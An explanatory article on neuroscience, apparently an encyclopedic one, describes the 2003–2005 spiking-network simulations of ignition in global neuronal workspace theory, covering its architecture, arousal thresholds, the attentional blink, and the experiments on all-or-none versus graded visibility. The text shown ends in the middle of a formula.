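# Computer simulations of ignition in global neuronal workspace theory, 2003–2005

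## What the simulations set out to explain and how the network is built

Global neuronal workspace theory is a theory of conscious access, the step by which information in the brain becomes available for report, memory and deliberate action. It proposes that a person becomes conscious of something when a set of neurons with long-distance connections takes up the information and shares it across the brain. Two computer models, published in 2003 and 2005, gave this idea a concrete mechanism. The cognitive neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, his colleague Claire Sergent and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux built the 2003 model, a network of simulated neurons that reproduces people's failure to notice the second of two stimuli presented in quick succession. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, used nearly the same network to study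 how spontaneous activity, which arises without any external stimulus, can help or block a signal from outside. The central event in both models is "ignition", a sudden change from a brief response to strong, self-sustaining activity across many areas that code for the same item. Dehaene (2026) still uses the simulations to teach the theory, drawing predictions from both in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, the first lecture of a course at the Collège de France in Paris.

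### From Baars's workspace to a neuronal one

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the original global workspace theory in the late 1980s. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* traces it to the question of how a nervous system that is mostly unconscious, works in parallel and has enormous capacity can produce a narrow stream of consciousness that handles one thing at a time. Baars borrowed his answer from artificial intelligence, where a global workspace was a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could cooperate on a problem. He proposed that specialised processors in the brain, for things like faces or spatial orientation, run in parallel and unconsciously. A content becomes conscious when one coalition of processors wins access to the workspace, which then broadcasts the coalition's output to all the other processors.

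Baars located the workspace only loosely, placing it mainly in a diffuse system of the brainstem and thalamus that regulates arousal. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, object that this conflates how awake a brain is with what it is conscious of. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, moved the workspace into the cortex. They distinguished specialised processors (for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention) from workspace neurons, which are excitatory cells whose long axons reach distant areas. Workspace neurons are scattered over the cortex, with high densities in prefrontal and parietal regions, and send signals back down that amplify some processors and suppress others. Only one pattern of workspace activity can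 exist at a time, because the active workspace neurons inhibit the rest.

The 1998 paper tested the scheme on the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour and has to name the ink colour. Each unit of the network stood for roughly a hundred neurons and had a graded activity level instead of spikes. Signals from above multiplied a unit's input from below by a factor between 0 and 2, so they could scale the incoming signal but not replace it. Direct connections were enough for reading the word aloud, so that task needed no workspace activity. When the rule switched to naming the ink colour, the network made a run of errors, and the resulting negative reward raised its vigilance. The workspace units then went through varying patterns for about 30 trials before settling on one that amplified the colour and suppressed the word.

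A network of that sort can learn a task, but its units are too coarse to compare millisecond by millisecond with recordings of firing neurons. In *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, Changeux and Dehaene (2008) treat their models of whole tasks and their models of neuronal physiology as separate lines of work, and acknowledge that they had not managed to build the task models out of detailed spiking neurons. The simulations of 2003 and 2005 belong to the physiological line, so they use realistic neurons but do not model a whole task.

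### The two phenomena

The first thing to explain was the attentional blink. *Visual attention* describes a simple version of the experiment. A viewer watches a stream of letters, one every 100 milliseconds, and afterwards reports whether it contained a T, which is easy. If the viewer has to look for both a T and an X, they do much worse on the second target when it appears 200 to 600 milliseconds after the first. Researchers call the first target T1, the second T2 and the gap between them the lag, which they measure in time or in items. At this rate, lag 2 is 200 milliseconds.

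The limits of the window vary by experiment. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* puts it at 200 to 500 milliseconds, and *Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception* at 100 to 600, though a T2 directly after T1 is usually detected ("lag 1 sparing"). The latter paper also reviews evidence that the brain processes missed targets extensively and that they fail only at the last stage, conscious perception. Psychologists have proposed several causes of the blink, including a delay in moving attention from T1 to T2, a bottleneck in working memory, and a side effect of suppressing the distractor that follows T1. In the 2003 model, the workspace is the bottleneck.

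The 2005 simulations set out to explain inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a demanding task fail to report a conspicuous object in front of their eyes. This can happen without a rapid stream of stimuli, and the object sometimes stays in view for seconds. In the standard cases recounted by Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, about half of viewers who counted basketball passes missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game, and in some experiments where people judged the arms of a cross, over 80% missed an unexpected shape nearby. Dehaene and Changeux suggested that private trains of thought could block a stimulus in the same way as a task.

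It is less clear now than it seemed in 2005 how blind these observers are. In one experiment, Nartker and colleagues asked people who had just denied noticing anything unusual which side an extra line had appeared on, and 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People were also reluctant to say they had noticed something. Some inattentional blindness may therefore be weakened rather than absent awareness, which fits less well with a model built around an all-or-none event.

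### The single neuron

Both simulations start from the same "integrate-and-fire" neuron. It treats the whole cell as a single electrical point with one voltage, the membrane potential V, which changes according to

C dV/dt = −(I_leak + I_NaP + I_KS + I_syn + I_SRA + I_input + I_neuromodul)

Here C is the membrane's capacitance (1 μF/cm²) and each I is a current. The leak current, I_leak, equals g_leak (V − V_rest), where g_leak is the membrane's passive conductance (0.1 mS/cm²) and V_rest its resting voltage. I_syn is the sum of three synaptic currents, I_GABA, I_AMPA and I_NMDA. When V passes −48 millivolts, the neuron fires. The program then records a spike, sends it to the connected neurons after a delay, and holds V at −80 millivolts for 4 milliseconds. The ratio of C to g_leak gives a time constant of 10 milliseconds, which is roughly how long a small disturbance in V takes to fade when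 only the leak current acts on the cell.

The leak term pulls V back toward −67 millivolts. I_NaP, a persistent sodium current, pushes the voltage up and grows as the voltage rises. I_KS, a potassium current that follows with a lag of several milliseconds, pulls it back down. Together, these two currents can make the membrane potential oscillate in the gamma range, about 20 to 100 cycles per second, even in a cell that receives no signal from its neighbours.

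Three currents come from other neurons. I_GABA carries inhibition, through receptors for the transmitter GABA, and draws the voltage toward −70 millivolts. I_AMPA and I_NMDA carry excitation through two kinds of receptor for the transmitter glutamate. AMPA receptors are fast: their effect decays with a time constant of 2.4 milliseconds, against 40 for NMDA receptors. The NMDA current also depends on the state of the receiving cell, because the model multiplies its conductance by

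m_NMDA = 1 / (1 + 0.280 e^(−V/16.1))

This factor is about 0.05 at the resting potential of −67 millivolts and about 0.15 just below the firing threshold. The same NMDA signal therefore produces about three times as much conductance in a cell that other inputs have already brought close to threshold. This voltage dependence serves the same function as the multiplying factor in the 1998 model.

I_SRA produces spike-rate adaptation, which makes a cell fire less readily after a period of rapid firing. Each spike slightly increases a conductance that pulls the voltage toward −70 millivolts, and this increase decays with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. I_input is the stimulus, which the program applies only to thalamic cells at the lowest level of the network.

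The last term, I_neuromodul, stands for arousal. It combines the excitatory effects of acetylcholine, noradrenaline and serotonin, which cells deep in the brain release widely over the cortex and thalamus. The equation subtracts every current, so a negative I_neuromodul raises the voltage, and more negative values represent greater arousal in both papers. In a cell with only the leak, a value of −1 μA/cm² would shift the resting voltage from −67 to −57 millivolts, and −1.9 would bring it to the firing threshold.

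### The column and the hierarchy

The neurons form thalamocortical columns. Each column has 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory cells, divided into four equal groups. Three groups are layers of cortex: layer IV, which receives input, the supragranular layers above it, and the infragranular layers below. The fourth is a matching sector of the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex. Where the design allows connections between two groups, each pair of cells has a 60% chance of being connected. Connection strengths and delays vary randomly by about 10% around the means below.

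| Connection | Receptor | Mean strength (mS/cm²) | Mean delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamus to layer IV | AMPA | 0.20 | 3 |
| Thalamus to infragranular | AMPA | 0.10 | 3 |
| Layer IV to supragranular | AMPA | 0.15 | 2 |
| Supragranular to infragranular | AMPA | 0.10 | 2 |
| Infragranular to layer IV and supragranular | AMPA | 0.05 | 7 |
| Infragranular to thalamus | AMPA | 0.075 | 8 |
| Supragranular to layer IV, next level up | AMPA | 0.05 | 3 |
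| Top-down, same item | NMDA | 0.05 | 8, 11 or 14 |
| Top-down, other item | NMDA | 0.025 | 8, 11 or 14 |
| Inhibition within a column | GABA | 0.12 | 2 |
| Inhibition of a rival column | GABA | 0.60 | 2 |

Strengths are comparable only within one receptor type, because the model scales each type's response by a different constant.

The network has 960 neurons arranged in eight columns, two at each of four levels called A, B, C and D. At each level, one column codes for the first item and the other for the second. Levels A and B represent early perceptual areas such as the primary visual cortex. Levels C and D represent association areas of the temporal, parietal, frontal and cingulate cortex, where workspace neurons are common.

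Bottom-up connections, which carry activity from sensory to higher areas, climb one level at a time through AMPA receptors. Top-down connections run from each level to every level beneath it, so D reaches C, B and A directly. They use NMDA receptors, take longer over greater distances, and are twice as strong between columns that code for the same item. Since NMDA receptors work poorly in an inactive cell, top-down signals mostly amplify activity that a stimulus has already started. Bottom-up and top-down signals can then reinforce each other, and this loop makes ignition possible. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux presented the use of AMPA receptors for bottom-up connections and NMDA receptors for top-down ones as one possible arrangement.

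Columns compete through inhibition. Inhibitory cells contact only their own layer, but they act five times as strongly on a rival column as on their own. In the 2003 network, rival columns inhibit each other only in C and D. The two items have separate pathways through A and B because the attentional blink also occurs between targets far apart in space, and even between a sound and an image. Such pairs are unlikely to compete at an early stage.

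In the methods section of the 2005 paper, inhibitory cells act on competing columns "within the same area", and the exemption for A and B is not repeated. But Dehaene and Changeux refer there to "area A1" and "area A2", and the network diagram they reprinted in 2008 labels A1, A2, B1 and B2 as four areas, but C and D as one area each. If the two items occupy different areas at the lower levels, the rule already exempts them. The suppression they report in C and D fits that reading, so the wiring was most likely the same in both papers.

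### What 2005 added, and what both models leave out

The 2005 model has the same neuron, column and four-level hierarchy as the 2003 model, but treats spontaneous activity differently. In 2003, spontaneous activity came only from the oscillating sodium and potassium currents, and the simulation was deterministic, so the same starting state always produced the same run. In 2005, Dehaene and Changeux kept this version and added one without those two currents, in which each cell's firing threshold varies randomly at every time step, with a mean of −48 millivolts and a standard deviation of 5. They also tried a mixture in which only the excitatory thalamic cells, a sixth of the total, oscillate spontaneously. The choice made little difference to the behaviour of the full network, and they report only the oscillating version for that network.

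The 2003 simulations held the neuromodulatory current, which represents arousal, near −1 μA/cm² to model a wakeful, attentive brain with little spontaneous firing. The 2005 simulations also varied arousal, using currents from 0 to −2 μA/cm².

Neither the 2003 nor the 2005 network learns, whereas the 1998 network adjusted its connections by reward, and neither has an evaluation system to pick out which stimuli matter. Each level has only one column per item, so the higher areas repeat the identity of the stimulus and cannot work out anything more abstract about it. Both networks lack the slow rhythms of sleep, so turning arousal down quiets them without reproducing sleep realistically. Neither models task instructions, so the 2003 network always processes both targets, while people told to ignore T1 largely stop showing the attentional blink. The 2003 simulation also presents T2 as a brief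 pulse, without the masking images that human experiments use to cut T2 short.

The network has no parts for reporting, remembering or acting. Changeux and Dehaene describe its top level as the point of contact with other workspace areas, which they did not simulate. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux therefore used the firing rate of the T2 cells in areas C and D as a stand-in for a person saying "I saw it".

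## How a brief stimulus becomes sustained activity, and why it is all or none

A stimulus sets off activity that travels up the network from level A to level D. If the stimulus is very short, the activity passes through each column once and dies away, but when it lasts slightly longer, the columns that code for it start firing again at every level and continue for 200 to 300 milliseconds. These two outcomes result from the way the columns excite one another, not from a rule written into the program.

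### The ignition loop

The transmission delays limit how quickly the columns can do this. Along the shortest route, the delays total 20 milliseconds from the thalamus to the upper layers of D, and the direct connection from D back to A adds 14. The round trip takes longer than this because each cell needs time to reach its firing threshold and because the top-down connections act slowly. In the model, the effect of a spike peaks about 1 millisecond after it arrives at an AMPA receptor, but about 10 milliseconds after it arrives at an NMDA receptor.

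When top-down signals arrive while the lower-level cells are still partly excited, those cells fire more, and the loop between the levels begins to amplify its own activity. Dehaene and Changeux called this self-amplification "ignition", a term they took from earlier work on cell assemblies, which are groups of neurons that excite one another. Only the columns coding for one item ignite, while inhibition suppresses the columns coding for competing items.

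Firing in the lowest area therefore peaks twice, first from the bottom-up pulse and later from top-down amplification. Only the early peak's length follows the length of the stimulus.

In an isolated column, by contrast, firing stayed high only while the stimulus lasted and then fell rapidly. Activity can loop from the thalamus through the layers of cortex and back, with 15 milliseconds of transmission delay, but at the strengths Dehaene and Changeux chose, these loops cannot sustain it. The column's response was also graded. When Dehaene and Changeux varied the strength of a 500-millisecond stimulus together with the level of arousal, the two effects roughly added up, except that very weak stimuli produced spikes only if arousal was high enough.

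To test whether the long-distance connections sustained activity, Dehaene and Changeux disabled the top-down ones in the full network. The early peak survived and the late peak disappeared, so activity again lasted only as long as the stimulus. When they weakened the top-down connections or made them sparser, ignition required a longer stimulus. If the connections were too weak or too sparse, no stimulus could produce ignition. They predicted that cooling distant association areas in animals should similarly reduce the late peak in visual cortex and spare the early one. They expected cooling to raise the threshold for ignition rather than prevent ignition entirely, because it would probably leave some of the many top-down loops intact.

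The test shows that ignition in this network depends on top-down connections. Local loops failed to sustain activity without long-distance loops at the strengths chosen for them, but they might do so at other strengths.

### A toy example

A much simpler system shows why a loop of this kind has a threshold. The example is only an illustration and does not come from the papers. Suppose that a single number r, between 0 and 1, describes the activity of all the columns coding for one item. It changes according to

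10 ms × dr/dt = −r + S

where S is 1 if w·r + input is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The term w·r is the excitation that the columns send back to themselves, and w is the strength of that feedback. Activity therefore moves toward 1 when feedback and input together exceed 0.5, and toward 0 when they do not, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds.

If w is 1 and a stimulus supplies an input of 0.6, the input alone exceeds 0.5, so r rises from 0 as 1 − e^(−t/10 ms). It passes 0.5 after 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 milliseconds. When the stimulus ends, only the feedback remains, and it exceeds 0.5 only if r does. A stimulus lasting 6 milliseconds therefore raises r to 0.45, after which r falls back to 0, while one lasting 8 milliseconds raises r to 0.55, after which r continues up to 1.

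Weaker feedback makes ignition harder. With w at 0.8, r has to reach 0.625 before the feedback can sustain it, and reaching that level takes 9.8 milliseconds. With w at 0.5 or less, feedback can never exceed 0.5, so activity dies out after any stimulus, however long. Dehaene and Changeux saw the same pattern when they weakened the top-down connections.

Without a stimulus, the system with w = 1 has two stable states, at 0 and 1, divided by the value 0.5. The stimulus temporarily removes the lower state. When the stimulus ends, that state returns, and r settles at 0 if it is below 0.5 or at 1 if it is above. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, found that a simplified cortical circuit behaves in the same way, with an unstable state as the dividing line.

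Maia and Cleeremans (2005), in *Consciousness*, agree that recurrent connections briefly sustain the state in the 2003 model, but they attribute the all-or-none character of access to inhibition between competing representations. The toy system has no inhibition and still has only two outcomes, so excitatory feedback alone can produce all-or-none behavior. Both may contribute in the full network. Dehaene and Changeux do not report a run in which they removed the inhibition between columns but kept the top-down excitation, which would have separated the two effects.

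### Arousal and the critical duration

The shortest stimulus that ignites the network depends on arousal. Dehaene and Changeux varied the neuromodulatory current and ran 20 trials at each stimulus duration. The table lists the critical duration and the spontaneous activity of a single column at each current.

| Neuromodulatory current (μA/cm²) | Spontaneous activity in a column | Shortest stimulus that ignites the network |
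|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | Gamma oscillations and some spikes | 5 ms |
| −0.8 | Gamma oscillations just beginning | 15 ms |
| −0.6 | None | Over 30 ms |
| Closer to 0 | None | No stimulus is enough |

Varying the intensity of the stimulus instead of its duration produced similar results. At the lowest arousal, even long and intense stimuli activated only the thalamus and the first cortical steps in area A1.

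Arousal has this effect because it brings every cell closer to its firing threshold. The stimulus then produces more spikes, and each cell responds more strongly to the signals its neighbours send back. In an isolated column these gains add up smoothly, but in the full network the loop multiplies them. Similarly, in the toy system, adding a constant 0.1 to the drive to represent arousal lowers the activity needed at the end of the stimulus from 0.5 to 0.4 and the critical duration from 6.9 to 5.1 milliseconds.

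At a neuromodulatory current of −0.6, the network is silent until a stimulus arrives, but a long enough stimulus can still ignite it. *Assessing Consciousness* (2005), the plain-language summary published alongside the paper, omits this case and describes a single threshold, below which nothing can ignite the network and above which spontaneous activity appears. Dehaene and Changeux conclude that stimuli need "a minimal level of spontaneous activity or 'wakefulness'" to get past the early stages. In their simulations, however, the network needs enough neuromodulatory current but not spontaneous activity. They tentatively compare the silent but ignitable network to the minimally conscious state, in which patients with severe brain injuries show fluctuating signs of perception.

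Because the model's threshold for conscious perception depends on arousal, Dehaene and Changeux predicted that people would need a longer stimulus to see it after sleep deprivation. Drugs such as nicotine, which imitate one of the brain's arousal signals, might shorten the duration needed. They also cite evidence that people with schizophrenia need longer or stronger masked stimuli to perceive them consciously, although their unconscious processing of such stimuli is intact. Weak top-down connections would produce this pattern in the model, and Dehaene and Changeux predicted that nicotine might partly correct it. But low arousal also raises the threshold in the model, so the pattern alone cannot identify the cause.

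### Why the same stimulus sometimes fails

Near the critical duration, the same stimulus ignites the network on only some trials. Dehaene and Changeux presented a 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times with the current fixed at −0.9. The early peak appeared on most trials, even in area D, and varied little in timing and size. The late peak varied far more, and could be intense and prolonged or missing. Firing rates in area A1 between 75 and 225 milliseconds after the stimulus had a bimodal distribution, forming two clusters with few trials between them.

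Dehaene and Changeux then averaged the simulated local field potential (in this model, the mean voltage of a column's excitatory cells) separately for trials with more than 40 spikes per second in that window and trials with fewer than 15. The two averages were nearly identical until about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, then diverged abruptly. Excluding the intermediate trials makes the contrast look sharper, but the bimodal distribution does not depend on excluding them.

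The program has no random events, but the same stimulus can give different results because the network is not always in the same state when the stimulus arrives. Spontaneous oscillations keep changing the cells' voltages, and each cell's recent spikes affect how easily it fires again. In the toy system, a 6-millisecond stimulus fails to cause ignition if r starts at 0, because r reaches only 0.45. If r starts at 0.2, the same stimulus raises it to 0.56 and the system ignites.

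Dehaene and Changeux tested whether overall measures of activity in the last 100 milliseconds before the stimulus could predict ignition without knowing the state of every cell. They tried the mean firing rate, the mean field potential, and the phase and amplitude of the oscillations. Only the phase of the oscillations in area A1 predicted ignition (p < 0.045). Ignition was more likely when the first spikes evoked by the stimulus reached A1 while its cells were relatively close to threshold.

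This mechanism is plausible, since a gamma cycle lasts about 30 milliseconds and a 15-millisecond stimulus covers only half of it, but the statistical evidence is thin. If four independent measures had no relation to the outcome, at least one would still fall below p = 0.05 about 19% of the time, and Dehaene and Changeux mention no correction for this. More simulated trials could have settled the matter. The comparison with animals is also loose. Dehaene and Changeux cite a study of monkeys in which the strength of firing in the primary visual cortex before a faint stimulus partly predicted whether the animal would report it. In the 100 simulated trials, the firing rate before the stimulus did not predict the outcome, though changing the model's level of arousal would alter both the firing rate and the chance of ignition.

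Averaging can make all-or-none trials look gradual. If a longer stimulus ignites the network more often, average activity rises smoothly with duration, even though hardly any single trial is intermediate. Dehaene and Changeux suggest that this could explain the S-shaped curve that psychologists find when they plot how often people see a brief stimulus against its duration. Such a curve is weak evidence for ignition, because a graded signal with random noise and a fixed cut-off for saying "seen" produces the same shape, so the distribution of single trials is more informative.

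### Why ignition ends

In the model, spike-rate adaptation ends the self-sustaining activity. Each spike adds 0.01 mS/cm² to a cell's adaptation conductance. In a cell firing steadily at 50 spikes per second, this conductance would build up toward 0.1 mS/cm², as large as the cell's leak conductance. Eventually the excitation from other cells can no longer overcome the adaptation, and the activity collapses. Ignition is therefore a metastable state, which sustains itself only for a while. When Dehaene and Changeux set the adaptation conductance to zero, the activity continued more or less indefinitely.

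The duration of 200 to 300 milliseconds thus depends on the chosen parameters, and Dehaene and Changeux call it only indicative. But they regard it as a general property that once a brief stimulus has ignited the network, activity lasts for a roughly fixed time, however long the stimulus was. With the current at −0.9, that time was about 230 milliseconds. Stimuli longer than this kept the network active only while they lasted, because the cells had already adapted and could not continue on their own.

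The toy system has the same two regimes when fatigue is subtracted from the drive. Fatigue here grows from the start of the stimulus as 1 − e^(−t/200 ms), the curve that adaptation follows during steady firing. With w = 1 and r close to 1, feedback minus fatigue falls to 0.5 after 200 × ln 2, or about 139 milliseconds, and activity collapses then whether the stimulus lasted 20 milliseconds or 100. A 300-millisecond stimulus keeps r high throughout, but fatigue has reached 0.78 by the end, so activity fades as soon as the stimulus ends. Fatigue also raises the critical duration slightly, from 6.9 to 7.7 milliseconds.

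Dehaene and Changeux compared the two regimes with an experiment that Robert Efron published in 1970. Efron asked people to judge when brief visual stimuli began and ended. The two participants whose data they replotted judged all stimuli shorter than about 130 milliseconds to last about 130 milliseconds. For longer stimuli, their judgments followed the actual duration. The simulation gives a curve of the same shape, but it bends 100 milliseconds later. Weaker excitation or stronger adaptation could move the bend, so the mismatch does not refute the model. The shared shape is only weak evidence for the model, since any self-sustaining response that weakens at a fixed rate would produce it, including one confined to the early visual system. Dehaene and Changeux leave open whether local or global loops cause the effect.

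### Two kinds of transition

Dehaene and Changeux distinguish the jump into ignition from another transition, the onset of spontaneous gamma oscillations as arousal rises. Both are bifurcations, changes in the number or stability of a system's possible states as a parameter varies. In the toy system, one occurs when w rises above 0.5 and a second stable state appears.

The onset of oscillations is a Hopf bifurcation, which can be illustrated with a weight hanging on a spring. Friction normally brings the weight to rest after a push. If something gradually cancelled the friction, the bouncing would take longer and longer to die out, and past a critical point the weight would settle into a steady oscillation. In the type of Hopf bifurcation found here, called supercritical, the size of this oscillation starts from zero and grows with the square root of the distance past the critical point,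 so going four times as far past it doubles the size.

In a single model neuron, the voltage is steady until the neuromodulatory current reaches a critical value of about −1.1 μA/cm², beyond which it oscillates. The oscillation begins at 30 to 35 cycles per second and speeds up only slightly as the current strengthens, but its amplitude grows continuously from zero. At about −1.7, it is large enough to produce spikes. In a whole column, oscillations begin at about −0.8 and spikes at about −0.9, because the cells differ slightly and the most excitable ones start early. The spikes then link the cells, which oscillate together in irregular bouts of 100 to 150 milliseconds.

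Columns with random firing thresholds instead of oscillating cells also produced a gamma rhythm. The rhythm came from the loop between thalamus and cortex, where 15 milliseconds of transmission delay plus the time the cells need to charge up give a cycle of about 25 milliseconds, or 40 cycles per second.

Dehaene and Changeux connect this transition with waking up. The oscillations appear at a definite threshold and grow smoothly, but they have a characteristic frequency from the start. Dehaene and Changeux predicted that the power of fast brain rhythms, which is proportional to the square of their amplitude, would rise linearly just above the threshold of wakefulness. A rival model of anaesthesia by Steyn-Ross and colleagues predicted a sudden jump in power instead. Experiments could in principle decide between the two, although oscillations with near-zero amplitude are hard to detect in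 noisy recordings.

Dehaene and Changeux call ignition a first-order transition, a term from physics for abrupt changes such as the freezing of water. Firing rates, gamma oscillations and synchrony between areas all jump together. The main evidence is the bimodal trials, in which the same stimulus at the same level of arousal led to two very different outcomes. The comparison with freezing is imperfect because ice stays frozen, while the ignited state ends on its own as adaptation builds up. Ignition therefore counts as a separate state only over times too short for much adaptation.

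Gamma activity accompanies both transitions and also occurs when a column processes a stimulus locally, so detecting it in a recording does not show that ignition has occurred. Dehaene and Changeux expected some gamma synchrony without conscious access, but expected it to be stronger and to link more distant areas during conscious access. In their model, the oscillations carry no information and are a by-product of cells exciting one another in loops.

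## How one active representation keeps another out: the attentional blink and spontaneous thought

When the columns for one item ignite, they inhibit the columns for the competing item in the two higher areas, C and D. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux used this competition in 2003 to explain the attentional blink. In 2005, Dehaene and Changeux applied it to stimuli that arrive when the network is already spontaneously active.

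### The simulated blink

Each trial began with a 40-millisecond pulse to the thalamic cells that code for T1. A similar pulse went to the T2 cells 0 to 400 milliseconds later. T1 reliably ignited the network, with sustained firing in its columns about 80 milliseconds after the first burst. Meanwhile, inhibition pushed the T2 cells in C and D further from their firing threshold.

A T2 pulse that arrived during this period still produced a normal burst in A and B, where the two items do not compete. But the inhibited T2 cells in C and D barely responded, so they sent no amplifying signals back down, and the activity in A and B died out. A T2 pulse that came after T1's activity had decayed ignited just as T1 had. The firing of T2 cells in C and D, the model's measure of seeing, therefore dipped at intermediate lags and recovered at longer ones.

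T2 also produced sustained firing when it arrived at the same time as T1, presumably because T1 had not yet had time to suppress it. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux do not report what happened to T1 on those trials. This would be useful to know because Potter and colleagues found in 2002 that people shown two words about 50 milliseconds apart report the second better than the first.

In *La temporalité du traitement conscient*, a lecture from March 2026, Dehaene describes a later experiment in which T1 was so faint that people saw it only some of the time. They missed T2 only when they had seen T1. This fits the account well, because a T1 that failed to ignite in the network would leave no lasting inhibition.

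Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux tested whether the blink depends on long-distance feedback by changing the top-down connections at a lag of 100 milliseconds, a lag that normally produces a blink. They removed these connections, halved their strength, or kept only those between neighbouring levels. In all three cases, T2 activity reached C and D and the blink disappeared, because T1 no longer occupied those areas long enough to keep T2 out.

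Without top-down connections, no stimulus can ignite the altered network, so T2's activity in C and D can only be a passing burst. By the theory's own standard, neither target would become conscious. The test shows that feedback creates the bottleneck, but it also shows that firing in C and D is a flawed measure of seeing, because a brief burst can count as a success.

The simulation presents T2 as a brief pulse of input, which takes the place of the mask that follows T2 in human experiments. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux suggested that such a brief T2 acts as a "tracer" of whether the workspace is occupied at that moment.

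That is a reasonable shortcut, but masks may do more than shorten a signal. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found in 2003 that four dots around T2, without covering it, caused a blink as large and as long as an ordinary letter mask did. Without a mask, people still see T2, but later. Dehaene describes T2 as being held in an unconscious buffer until the brain has finished with T1. A longer T2 pulse might reproduce this delay in the network by outlasting T1's activity, but the 2003 simulation paper includes no such run.

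### How visible was the second target?

In the simulation, T2 firing in area D had a bimodal distribution across trials at a fixed lag, because small differences in the network's state determined whether T2 ignited. If the human blink works the same way, people should see T2 either fully or not at all on each trial, and the smooth dip in average performance should come from mixing the two kinds of trial.

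Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux tested this with ten French students, and *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* (Sergent and Dehaene, 2004) gives the full results. The students watched a stream of letter strings, one every 86 milliseconds. The first target (T1) was XOOX or OXXO. The second (T2) was a French number word, such as CINQ, on half of the 384 trials and a blank screen on the rest. A scale appeared 215 milliseconds after T2, so the students had little time to forget it. They rated T2's visibility by moving a cursor to one of 21 positions, from "not seen" (0%) to "maximal visibility" (100%), and then reported the middle letters of T1.

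Their average ratings dipped and recovered, but not at the same lags as in the network.

| Lag in the simulation | Simulated T2 | Nearest lag in the experiment | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Blocked | 86 ms | 73% |
| 250 ms | Ignites | 258 ms | 51.5% |
| Not simulated | – | 688 ms | 80% |

The simulated blink comes earlier than the human one. The network blinks at a lag at which people do fairly well, and it has recovered by the lag at which they do worst. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux acknowledged the mismatch. They had based their transmission delays on the visual areas of monkeys, and signals should take longer to travel between distant areas of the human brain. The strength of excitation and adaptation determines how long T1 stays active, which affects how long the simulated blink lasts. The researchers expected the demands of the task to matter too. Adjusting these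 values could probably bring the simulated and human curves together, but the simulation currently explains why a blink should begin and end without explaining its timing.

The distribution of single ratings is a better test of the all-or-none claim. At the 258-millisecond lag, when T2 was present, 21.7% of ratings were at zero and 21.4% were at the maximum. The other 57% fell in between, so Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux's 2003 statement that participants "almost never used intermediate cursor positions" is literally false. However, counting only ratings at the two ends is too strict a standard, because even at the longest lag, when T2 was easy to see, only 49.3% of ratings were at the maximum.

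Sergent and Dehaene therefore used a regression to fit the whole distribution of ratings at each shorter lag as a weighted sum of two others, the distribution for a T2 present at the longest lag and the distribution when T2 was absent. The weighted sum accounted for more than 91% of the variance at every lag, and both distributions contributed significantly. If the blink had made every T2 somewhat fainter, ratings would have gathered in the middle of the scale, and no weighted sum of the two would have fit well.

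This is good evidence for two groups of trials, but weaker evidence that the blink left the seen trials unaffected. If it did, the average rating of 51.5% during the blink implies that people saw T2 on roughly 61% of trials, since ratings averaged 80% at the longest lag and 7% when T2 was absent. Maximum ratings should then have occurred on about 30% of all trials (0.61 × 49.3%), well above the 21.4% observed. The zeros fit better, with at least 23% expected and 21.7% observed. Perhaps people who saw T2 during the blink saw it a little less clearly. Differences between participants could also explain the gap, because those with the smallest blink may have rarely used the top of the scale.

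### When ratings were graded

Sergent and Dehaene tested whether the cursor scale itself led people to choose one end or the other. They had ten people rate a single number word that lasted between 14 and 86 milliseconds before a mask replaced it. This time the ratings formed one peak, which moved gradually up the scale as the word lasted longer. A third experiment combined the two designs. With a 57-millisecond T2 at the 258-millisecond lag, 15.1% of ratings were at zero and a second peak lay near 65%. People could evidently give graded ratings and still report seeing nothing on some trials.

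People's ratings of masked words rose smoothly in the control, which rules out a simple response bias but creates a problem for the model. The network ignites suddenly once a stimulus lasts longer than a critical duration, and the 2003 paper predicted a sudden transition in brain activity as a stimulus becomes steadily more visible.

Sergent and Dehaene replied that a longer word lets more information into consciousness. Participants described seeing a few features at first, then single letters, then groups of letters and finally the whole word. Each stage might have its own sharp threshold, and the ratings seemed to jump between 29 and 43 milliseconds. This explanation may well be right, but the network can't be used to test it because it has only one column per item at each level and so can't represent part of a word. The reply also makes the theory harder to test, since a series of many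 small steps would look like a gradual increase.

Dehaene now presents masking as all-or-none too. His 2026 lecture shows ratings from the blink beside ratings from a masking experiment, and both sets have two peaks. The masking experiment always showed the digit for 16 milliseconds and varied the delay before the mask. Whether masking appears all-or-none may therefore depend on whether an experiment varies the target's duration or the delay before the mask.

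### Is the blink always all-or-none?

Other researchers soon questioned the method. Overgaard, Rote and colleagues challenged the 2004 conclusion in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?* by comparing different ways of reporting an experience. Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2011) ran four blink experiments for *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink* and found that the all-or-none pattern depended on the task. It disappeared when people bet on their answers instead of rating what they had seen, or when the target was harder to identify. Elliott, Baird and Giesbrecht (2016) also argued for partial awareness during the blink in *Consciousness isn’t all-or-none*.

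Another approach avoids ratings altogether. Asplund and colleagues (2014), in *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception*, measured how far people's reports of T2 were from the truth. In one version, people saw a stream of coloured circles containing two squares and reported the colour of each square. The analysis treats the errors, measured in degrees around a colour wheel, as a mixture:

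p(error) = (1 − g) × bell curve of width σ + g × 1/360

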